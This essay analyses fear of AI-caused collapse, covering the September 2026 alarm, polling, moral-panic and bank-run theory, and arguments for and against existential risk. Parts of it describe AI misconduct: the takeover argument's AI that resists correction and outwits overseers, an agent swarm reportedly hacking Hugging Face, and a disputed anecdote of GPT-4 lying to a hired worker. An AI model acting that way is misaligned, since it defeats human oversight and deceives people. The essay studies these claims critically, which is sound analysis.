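# Fear of AI-caused collapse: whether it rests on mistaken beliefs, and whether false beliefs about AI do harm

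## The two questions and the terms they need

Fear of AI-caused collapse is the worry that artificial intelligence will bring down civilisation or wipe out humanity. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated it for years. In September 2026 the debate became national in the United States, and some people who rejected the fear said that the fear itself was the danger.

That argument contains two questions. The first is whether the fear rests on mistakes about what AI can do. The second is whether a false belief that a technology is dangerous or capable can cause serious harm through the way people respond to it. People who answer one of these questions often write as though they had answered both.

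### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far outdoes people and builds its own successors. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

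Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

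By the weekend the chief executives had joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a truce among the companies, at least in principle. Amodei could point to an event in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

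President Trump answered on Monday 14 September, posting that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

At the same time, the polling firm Public First was surveying 2,064 American adults online for Politico. It found that 63% thought AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The largest group within the 63% therefore chose the mildest of the three answers, which is easy to miss in a headline such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In the same poll, 48% wanted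 a pause in AI development and 31% did not.

Three days after Coxon's post, the journalist Reed Albergotti published *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026), a title adapted from Franklin Roosevelt's line about the banking crisis of 1933. The article argues more narrowly that people who blindly believe AI could kill everyone will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate.

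### Why the questions come apart

Trump made two claims. He called the danger a "hoax", meaning that it is not real, and he said that fearing it does damage because it slows America down while China presses on. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reported that he combined the claims on the same day in a call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Neither claim supports the other, because a slowdown might hand China the lead even if Hubinger is right about the odds, and might do no harm even if the danger is imaginary.

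A theatre fire is a smaller example of the same point. If the building is burning and the crowd crushes three people to death at the exit, the fear was correct but still caused their deaths. If someone wrongly thinks they smell smoke and the audience files out calmly, the fear was mistaken but everyone lost only ten minutes. So proving that fear of AI does harm would not prove that the fear is false, or vice versa.

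Calling this particular fear "mistaken" is also difficult because Hubinger gave a probability. He put humanity's chance of survival at up to 90%, so if we are still here in 2036, that will not refute him. A probability can still be a bad one if the person reasoned from a false picture of what AI systems can do, or from an argument with a broken step. The question here is therefore about the beliefs behind the fear, which people can check before the decade is out. Polls don't settle it either. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* remarks of the Politico figures that majority opinion is not a good proxy for reality on the issue of extinction.

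### Four ways to be wrong about a technology

People can overestimate or underestimate both how dangerous a technology is and how well it works. A man who overestimates the danger of flying drives a thousand kilometres to a wedding, although driving is riskier. A family that underestimates the danger of a petrol generator runs it in the garage during a power cut, and carbon monoxide seeps into the bedrooms. A driver who overestimates how well a satnav works follows it into a river. A clerk who underestimates how well a spreadsheet works adds up a column by hand and gets the total wrong.

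A *belief in danger* is the belief that a technology will cause grave harm, and a *belief in capability* is the belief that it can do a given thing. Either belief may be true or false. The two have little to do with each other for generators and aeroplanes, but they are closely linked for AI because the feared harm mostly comes from the machine being very good at things. Coxon's post, which Gardels quotes at length, begins with capability (systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power) and then moves to danger (they could kill everyone by the end of the decade).

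A doubter can therefore deny that AI will become so capable, or accept that it will and deny that this leads to mass death. People in opposite camps can also make the same mistake. The science writer Philip Ball argues in Prospect that enthusiasts and prophets of doom are closer than they look, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. If that power is an illusion, the investor who expects a fortune from AI and the researcher who expects extinction have both overestimated its capability. Someone who thinks of chatbots as glorified autocomplete is likely to underestimate both the usefulness and the danger of AI if its power is real.

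### Collapse and existential risk

*Civilisational collapse* here means a lasting, large-scale breakdown of the institutions, supply systems and order on which a society depends, up to and including extinction. *Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. If power and food supplies failed across several continents for fifty years and the survivors then rebuilt, that would be a collapse but not an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have kept its future prospects. An existential catastrophe could also happen without a collapse, for example if a tyranny that nobody could ever remove kept power and food supplies running.

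The September warnings covered harms of very different sizes. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying. Amodei's swarm, whose damage he put in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, would be a disaster far short of that, and perhaps short of collapse too. A good argument against extinction by AI may therefore not show that the fear of collapse is mistaken. In the blog post *So, what's the beef with AI?*, Orsi (2026) does not take talk of extinction within five to ten years very seriously, but objects just as much to people who conclude that there is nothing to worry about, since a world like that of *Mad Max* would be bad enough.

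### Moral panic and technology panic

People who think the alarm is foolish call it a moral panic. PJ Media's opinion column *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) groups it with the Salem witch trials. Ball writes of "the current panic". The term "moral panic" comes from sociology, where it has a fairly exact meaning.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to the mods and rockers, rival youth groups whose clashes at seaside resorts filled the newspapers in the 1960s. In the sequence Cohen described, a condition, event or group first comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media amplify the threat in simple, symbolic images, and public anxiety rises. Editors, clergy, politicians and accredited experts then pronounce on the problem and propose remedies, often new laws. Finally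 the condition fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen called the people who campaign against the threat "moral entrepreneurs" and the people they campaign against "folk devils". A panic can be about a real problem, such as the fights on the beaches, if people exaggerate how serious, widespread, typical or inevitable the harm is.

A *moral panic* is a surge of public alarm about a group or practice, out of proportion to the threat it poses. A *technology panic* is a surge of public alarm about a new technology, out of proportion to the harm it does. A technology panic doesn't require a folk devil, though people may cast the inventors or the users as one.

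Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned Cohen's idea into a checklist in *Moral Panics* (1994). They gave five marks:

- concern, meaning a raised level of worry that shows up in polls, press coverage and lobbying;
- hostility towards the people held responsible;
- consensus, at least within some sizeable part of society, that the threat is real and serious;
- disproportion, meaning more concern than the actual harm would justify;
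- volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up suddenly and tends to die down again.

An observer can look for four of these without knowing how dangerous the thing is. For AI, the results are mixed. Concern is plain, and there is some consensus. The figures in The Blaze's breakdown add up to about 61% of respondents on the right and 72% on the left who saw at least a moderate risk. Hostility exists, but its direction is odd, because some of the loudest moral entrepreneurs in September were the people who build the technology. PJ Media's column points out how strange it is for industry leaders to encourage a panic about their own product.

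Volatility is the weakest fit. The same column describes a sea change in public opinion in less than a year, but it compares the Politico poll with a December 2025 poll on a different subject, data centres. More than three years before the Politico poll, 61% of Americans already told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Politico's question was worded differently, so the two-point difference between that figure and its 63% is not evidence of a change. Still, the belief does not seem to have arisen in a week, though press and political attention did.

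Disproportion differs from the other marks of a moral panic because nobody can judge it without knowing at least roughly how large the true risk is. Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that "the concept of moral panic rests on disproportion", so calling the fear a panic depends on the one mark that polls and press cuttings cannot establish. If Hubinger's 10% is right, the expected toll among about eight billion people is 800 million deaths, and a country in which under half of adults want a pause is reacting too little. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and the same speeches and poll answers look badly overdone.

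Researchers can often compare the alarm in older panics with data, such as police records of child abductions by strangers. No such record exists for AI killing humanity, because it has never happened and nobody would survive to record it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the lab employees' percentages guesswork. If so, that counts equally against Hubinger's number and against any certainty that the alarm is out of proportion. A critic who calls this fear a panic therefore has to show what is wrong with the reasons for it.

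### What evidence of harm must show

*Belief-caused harm* is harm that comes from how people respond to a belief about a technology, with the technology's real abilities held fixed. If two worlds had the same machines but different beliefs about them, any extra harm in one world would be belief-caused.

True beliefs can cause such harm too, as in the burning theatre. To show that a false belief caused the harm, we need evidence that the belief was false, that people acted on it, and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Suppose the man who drove to the wedding dies in a crash on the way. His belief that flying was more dangerous was false, he acted on it by driving, and he would have flown if he had known driving was riskier. But if fog had closed the airport that day, he would have driven whatever he believed, so the false belief would not have caused his death.

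Whether a belief is false has to be judged by what was true when people formed it, because what they do next can change the facts. A warning that people heed may look silly afterwards, and people who act on a false belief can make it true, which sociologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy.

We cannot infer how people will act from what they believe. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents held the belief without naming AI as a top issue. Even if they are wrong about extinction, their belief harms no one if it doesn't change what they do.

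The events of September have not yet passed the test. AI-related shares fell on 14 September, and ABC News attributes the fall to the prospect of a slower build-out of data centres. Investors acted, and the calls for a slowdown plausibly explain why. But the two sides dispute whether the belief in danger behind those calls is false, so the losses cannot yet count as harm caused by a false belief.

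Albergotti's worry about neglected risks has trouble meeting the last condition. It assumes that people have a limited capacity for worry, and that those who fear extinction would otherwise have attended to nearer dangers. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put concern about a future AI threat to human survival at 73%, and the university's computer scientist Brian O'Neill noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. At least in that poll, alarm about extinction had not displaced the fear of people misusing AI. A poll cannot settle whether legislators and regulators, whose time is more limited, would have done more about jobs or fraud if there had been less alarm about extinction in September.

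## Theory: how a false belief about a technology can cause harm

Since the 1920s sociologists have studied what happens when people act on false beliefs, and economists later quantified parts of the process. Their examples are mostly banks, riots and wars, but much of the reasoning also applies to beliefs about machines.

### Beliefs with real consequences

The American sociologists William I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote in *The Child in America* (1928) that "if men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." This is now known as the Thomas theorem. Young explains in *Contributions of William Isaac Thomas to Sociology IV* that the Thomases were defending the use of personal case records as evidence, including those in which the writer elaborates a delusion of persecution. Such a record is useful for predicting what the writer will do next, even though it is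 unreliable about the facts.

The theorem means only that a false belief can have real effects, not that the belief becomes true. For example, a man who wrongly thinks his neighbours are poisoning him may sell his house at a loss.

Some false beliefs, however, become true because people act on them. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined the Last National Bank, a flourishing business in 1932. One Wednesday, a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that it was true from the start. Merton coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for this process.

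Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on astronomers' predictions. Some beliefs about technology affect whether they come true, and others do not. What the public thinks of a program does not affect whether it can break into a bank's computers today, but it does affect whether the bank survives a rumour that the program has emptied its accounts.

The Last National Bank is a parable, but Merton's main application was to race relations, where he had a real comparison. After the First World War, white American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton wrote that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers. He gave no figures,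 but this is the right sort of evidence because it shows what happened once unions stopped acting on the belief.

### A run on a sound bank, in numbers

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built a mathematical model of the bank run. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) works through an example with 100 depositors who each put in $1. The bank puts the money into an investment similar to a long loan, which is worth $1 per dollar invested if the bank sells it early and $2 if the bank holds it to the end. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

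Cautious people in that position would give up some of the final gain to get more if they have to withdraw early. The bank offers them this trade by promising 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells 32 of its 100 units to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, which gives the remaining 75 people 1.813 each, so they do better by waiting than by taking 1.28 early.

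The trouble starts if those patient depositors expect others like themselves to withdraw. If a fraction *f* of all depositors leaves early, each person who waits receives

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

| Share withdrawing early | Units the bank must sell | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 1.81 |
| 50% | 64 | 1.44 |
| 56.25% | 72 | 1.28 |
| 60% | 76.8 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 89.6 | 0.69 |
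| 78% | 99.8 | 0.01 |

If 56.25% of depositors withdraw, each person gets 1.28 whether they withdraw or wait. If more withdraw, waiting pays less than withdrawing, so a depositor who expects this should withdraw too. The bank runs out of money at about 78%, so it cannot pay the 79th person in full.

The same bank, with the same loans, can therefore see either withdrawals by only the 25 or a run, depending on which everyone expects. Small doubts matter little, since a patient depositor who expects 27% to withdraw will still wait. A run takes a large shift in expectations, and Diamond argues that this requires something that nearly everyone sees and believes others have seen.

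His example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. It could start a run even if many depositors know it is wrong, because they may expect others to believe it. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, makes the related point that a panic can be irrational for the group but rational for each person in it. So telling people the truth about the bank may not be enough. They may also need a reason to think others will stay calm, or a guarantee that protects their money whatever others do.

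Deposit insurance is such a guarantee. Merton reported that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average fell to 28. However, the figures include banks that really were insolvent, and other things changed besides insurance.

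Real bank runs may also have causes that are not in the model. The Cato Institute describes research suggesting that depositors in 1933 withdrew money to buy gold because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar once he took office. That expectation gave them good reason to do so even if they thought their banks were perfectly sound. Only records of actual runs can show how often a false belief about a bank was the cause.

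### Why one fear spreads and another dies

Unlike Diamond's patient depositors, real people differ in how easily they follow others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how much this can matter. He gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will join in.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window,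 but nobody else joins.

The average threshold in the two crowds differs by a hundredth of a point, but a newspaper would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Granovetter suggested that the same reasoning applies to rumours, since people differ in how many others they need to hear a rumour from before they pass it on.

The example depends on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) ran simulations in which people occasionally joined in too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of 3%. In groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the groups when there were no errors, and the other groups stayed quiet. With the errors, every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because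 someone eventually joined early and brought the crowd up to the next person's threshold. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 rounds, while groups of 10 remained hard to predict.

So a fear may die out in a village by chance, but chance is less likely to stop it in a large population where many people are nearly ready to act. Both papers are theoretical and contain no measurements of anyone's threshold. Polls about AI don't measure thresholds either, so the quarter of American voters who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues might act once a few others did, or might never act.

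### Four routes to serious harm

A false belief about a technology can do serious harm in at least four ways. People acting on the belief together may make it true. They may pay for precautions they do not need, or give a system more authority than it can handle. One government may also attack another because it expects to be attacked.

The bank run is an example of people acting together. It requires an institution that works only as long as most people trust it, a signal that everyone notices, and no insurer or authority able to step in. One bank's failure is far from a collapse, but a run on every bank would be much worse. Runs on food and fuel could follow if people believed an AI attack was about to cut off supplies. Panic buying can empty shops that would otherwise have had enough.

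Even then, it is hard to see how the panic alone could cause a lasting breakdown, because farms, power stations and skilled workers would still be there when it subsided. To cause civilisational collapse, a run would probably have to set off something, such as a war, that destroys those things or keeps people from using them for years.

### Precautions, and warnings that do not come true

The usual rule for precautions is to act when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss that acting would avert, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam has a 5% chance of failing this winter. A flood would do £400 million of damage, and a £6 million repair would remove the danger. The repair averts an expected loss of £20 million, so the town should pay for it.

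The engineer's warning was reasonable even though the flood was unlikely. Without the repair, the dam would have survived 95 out of 100 such winters. In the other five, the repair saves the town, but the residents can't tell which kind of winter they have had, because they see a £6 million bill and a dry valley either way.

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", more often called a self-defeating prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. In those five winters, the warning about the dam was self-defeating. When a predicted disaster never arrives, that doesn't prove that the warning was mistaken or that the precaution worked. This problem still complicates arguments about the Year 2000 computer bug. The town could settle the matter by looking for the crack that the engineer described, or by seeing what happened to similar dams that nobody repaired.

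Under this rule, a mistake about the danger matters only if it changes the town's decision. The repair costs £6 million, which is 1.5% of the £400 million loss, so it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1.5%. If the true chance was 2%, the engineer exaggerated, but the town would still have bought the repair even knowing this. If the true chance was 0.1%, the repair averted an expected loss of only £400,000, and the town wasted £5.6 million.

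Extinction is a hard case for this rule because the loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in risk can seem to justify almost any measure. Cutting the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, counting only people now alive. But the harm done by the measure also counts. If a pause in AI development cut the risk by that much but delayed medical treatments that would have saved 20,000 people, the pause would fail the test. If it caused the same delay but cut the risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average and pass easily. Anyone who defends or attacks a pause in this way needs to estimate the danger and how much the pause would reduce it.

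Needless precautions can be very expensive, but they rarely threaten collapse. A society that does without a new technology may be worse off than it might have been, but it keeps what it already had. To cause its own collapse, it would have to dismantle something it already depends on, such as its power supply, without a replacement, and continue after the damage became obvious. The danger is greater if one country tries to force its precautions on another, for example by bombing the other country's data centres.

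### Dennett's warning about incompetent machines

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the story of AI surpassing its creators and taking over to an urban legend. He accepted that this was possible in principle, but thought the alarm distracted people from the nearer danger of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence."

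Each step towards that danger looks sensible. A pocket calculator is better than a pencil for large sums, and a satnav is better than most drivers at keeping track of where they are. If a diagnostic system outperforms human doctors, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people do not fool themselves about what the machines understand and keep their own skills.

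Dennett doubted that they would manage the first. People credited Eliza, an early chatbot, with understanding it did not have, and he thought people would always be tempted to ask more of such systems than they were designed to do. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes a passage from his 2017 book that describes the danger as overestimating the comprehension of "our latest thinking tools". His remedies included ridiculing needlessly human touches in software, requiring advertisements to list a system's known shortcomings, and jailing people whose systems deliberately hide them.

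Only the part of this warning about overtrust concerns a false belief. A driver who follows the satnav into a river would have stopped if he had known its limits. Loss of skill can cause harm without any false belief. A driver may be right that the satnav is reliable and still forget how to read a map, which becomes dangerous when the satnav stops working.

Dennett wrote when IBM's Watson was a leading example of AI, so his description of machines that "can't think" is a weak basis for judging today's systems. His argument doesn't depend on that description, because harm of this kind comes from the gap between what a system can do reliably and what people let it decide, and people may be tempted to let a more capable system decide more. He later worried about machines' new ability to pass for people online. Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) reported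 his fear that these AI-made "counterfeit people" could destroy the trust on which civilisation depends.

Misplaced authority could conceivably bring about a collapse, even if nobody panicked until after the systems failed. Dennett claimed that if the internet crashed, panic would set in and "we could destroy society in a few days", but he gave no argument for the timescale. A single bad diagnostic system would kill patients in the hospitals that use it. A whole society would be at risk only if many essential services relied on systems that failed at the same time, and too few people remembered how to run those services by hand. Operators usually see smaller failures first, which give them a chance to correct their belief.

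### Striking first

Another of Merton's examples of a self-fulfilling prophecy is two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself for defence and sees the other's preparations as aggressive, which makes war more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a dangerous form of this problem at the RAND Corporation. His paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined whether two rational players could reason their way into war through a "multiplier" effect, as each worries about what the other fears.

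A false belief about a technology could start the process, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government estimates that starting a war would do it 70 units of harm and that suffering a surprise attack would do it 100. It should hold back unless it thinks an attack is more than 70% likely. Then it comes to believe, wrongly, that a rival's AI system can find all of the government's missile submarines. It now expects that a surprise attack would leave it defenceless and do it 1,000 units of harm, so striking first looks better if it thinks an attack is more than 7% likely.

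The rival knows that its system cannot find the submarines. But if it also knows that the first government believes it can, it has more reason to expect an attack, and so more reason to consider striking first. It is like the depositor who knows that the newspaper story is wrong and joins the queue anyway.

Cold War strategists tried to break this chain by putting missiles in underground silos and submarines, so that enough would survive a first strike to make it pointless. Convincing the other side of one's peaceful intentions is harder. The essay *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling on the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they could be the only people able to persuade the enemy that no surprise attack was coming.

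Of the four routes, this one leads most directly to collapse. A few leaders could start a large nuclear war in an afternoon, and it would kill people and destroy farms and power stations, which a bank run does not. This route requires two rivals with enough nuclear weapons for such a war, a belief that whoever strikes first gains a decisive advantage, and too little time or trust to check that belief. No nuclear war has begun this way, so the model shows that one could, but not how likely it is.

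### Jedlička's "social singularity"

These mechanisms might also work together, long before AI reaches the level that people expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls the result a social singularity, "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". A *technological singularity* means the arrival of AGI or a runaway growth in machine intelligence. A response counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI. A public backlash, protests or regulations that slow AI down are not enough by themselves.

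Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, developed the idea as a criticism of scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI. He thinks these scenarios cover how each loss of control leads to the next but leave out how people would fight back. Following Thomas and Merton, he assumes that people respond to what they think AI is doing. If a company lays off staff, who or what the public blames may matter more than the real cause. People who depend on AI for their living could become "AI-loyalists", those who have lost out could become "anti-AI radicals", and political polarisation could push the two groups into open conflict.

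The paper's most convincing point is that people can act together on an expectation before the expected thing exists, as in a bank run, so social upheaval could come before a technical breakthrough. Jedlička also points to early signs of organised resistance, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers. These examples show that some people already act on their expectations, but not that such action will grow into social upheaval.

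Jedlička relies mostly on history for that larger step, and some of his examples fit better than others. The Luddites of 1811–1812 and the Swing rioters of the 1830s smashed machines that employers had already installed, so they show that new technology can provoke revolt, but not that the expectation of it can. The printing press, which he links to the Reformation and more tentatively to the Thirty Years' War, has the same weakness as an example. Marxism fits better, because Marx's followers organised around a prediction about where industrial society was heading. But they were also reacting to factories and poverty that they could see, so it is hard to say how much the prediction added.

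Jedlička calls the historical analogies "mainly heuristic", or aids to thinking. He concedes that the timing and character of a social singularity are hard to predict, that the mechanisms might take years or decades, and that he has not specified when any of them becomes decisive. The upheaval could also end with the protesters suppressed and the status quo stronger. The paper therefore gives no basis for saying that a social singularity is likely or that it would amount to a collapse.

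A social singularity can also arise from a true belief. If people correctly foresee a catastrophe and stop it, that counts as one, and a very fortunate one. Jedlička notes that the idea of a technological singularity can defeat itself by mobilising people who prevent it. The alarm of September 2026 had not reached that point when company heads endorsed a truce in principle, since a truce would count only if it changed what they built. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the technological singularity might arrive anyway, and he does not rule out that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public believes.

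## Arguments that the fears are mistaken, and the replies

Most critics of the fear have in mind one scenario, in which an AI system takes over and kills everyone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning behind it, which is roughly as follows.

1. People cannot say exactly what they want a machine to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
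2. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal.
3. A machine that can improve its own intelligence may keep doing so until it far outdoes people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists.
5. Because it is better than they are at planning, persuasion and hacking, it wins.

A critic who refutes one of these links defeats this particular argument, but many critics instead attack its wording or the people who believe it. Swoboda and colleagues defend the fear against several popular objections. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he has a side in the dispute.

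### Is AGI an empty concept?

One argument is that we can't predict that AGI will destroy us because nobody can say what it is, let alone when it will arrive or what it will do. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Philip Ball writes in *Prospect* that people in the industry usually define AGI as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as the average person, but tend to leave out empathy and emotional intelligence when asked. He calls the remaining abilities, which engineers can perhaps build and companies can sell, "scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* adds that such a loose concept is especially prone to hype.

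The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance that by 2040 machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity", defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we cannot even tell from exam results whether AI will replace professional workers. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they also object to treating AGI as a milestone, on the grounds that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

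But a system can do great harm without meeting anyone's definition of general intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite a program designed to invent medicines, which researchers easily repurposed in 2022 to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. The takeover argument does need a machine with many abilities, but researchers can name those abilities (hacking, planning, persuasion) and test for each one separately.

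So the objection weakens forecasts that only give a date for "AGI", but it has little force against warnings that specify which capability is dangerous and why. Ball also says that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but that is out of date. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, and the language models that do it can also draft a contract or translate a letter.

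### Does the fear come from stories?

Ball traces the fear to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which mass-produced workers rebel and wipe out humanity. He thinks the AI industry has exploited this history, along with a flattering myth that its founders are geniuses, so brilliant that their inventions are dangerous and the rest of us cannot understand them. Others see religion in the fear. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* borrows the theological term for the study of the world's end.

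One argument against the fear is that people believe in AI catastrophe because of films, faith or vanity, which are unreliable sources, so the belief is false. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a belief from an unreliable source can still be true. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and anyone who feared them because of the novel was right. The argument would also count against optimistic predictions. Perry World House quotes Sam Altman promising that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, which sounds at least as religious as the warnings. If sounding religious made a prediction false, we could reject both his prediction and the warnings without examining the technology.

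The origin of a belief does matter when the belief has no other support. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* has no good reason to fear it. Stories can also distort the evidence, as Amanda Gefter shows in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari told two television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had hired a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied about having poor eyesight. Gefter checked the transcripts of the experiment and calls his version "wildly misleading". That is a good reason to stop using this anecdote as evidence that AI can manipulate people, and to check the other anecdotes used for the same purpose.

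Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also calls runaway AI a trope of science fiction, but it makes a further argument that doesn't depend on the idea's origin. It argues that the prediction becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", since AI might design vaccines or help to deflect an asteroid. That may well be right, but AI could be far more likely to save humanity than to destroy it and still be too dangerous. If Evan Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, humanity would be nine times as likely to survive the decade as to die in it, yet few people would board an aeroplane that had a 10% chance of killing them.

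### Is the fear marketing?

One argument is that the warnings are sales talk, since many come from AI companies, which gain if investors think their products are immensely powerful. Established companies can also gain from rules that burden newcomers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic was the only major AI company to support a Californian transparency law publicly. Its co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company favoured thresholds that protect start-ups, which counts against the claim that it wants rules to shut them out.

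O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a subtler sales pitch, in which technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The sums at stake are large enough to tempt people. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic could be valued at roughly $2 trillion when it goes public as planned (*Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*).

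It is less clear whether frightening people brings in money. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams that AI will kill us all. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success in 2022 set off both the spending and the alarm, and they note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. The timing fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

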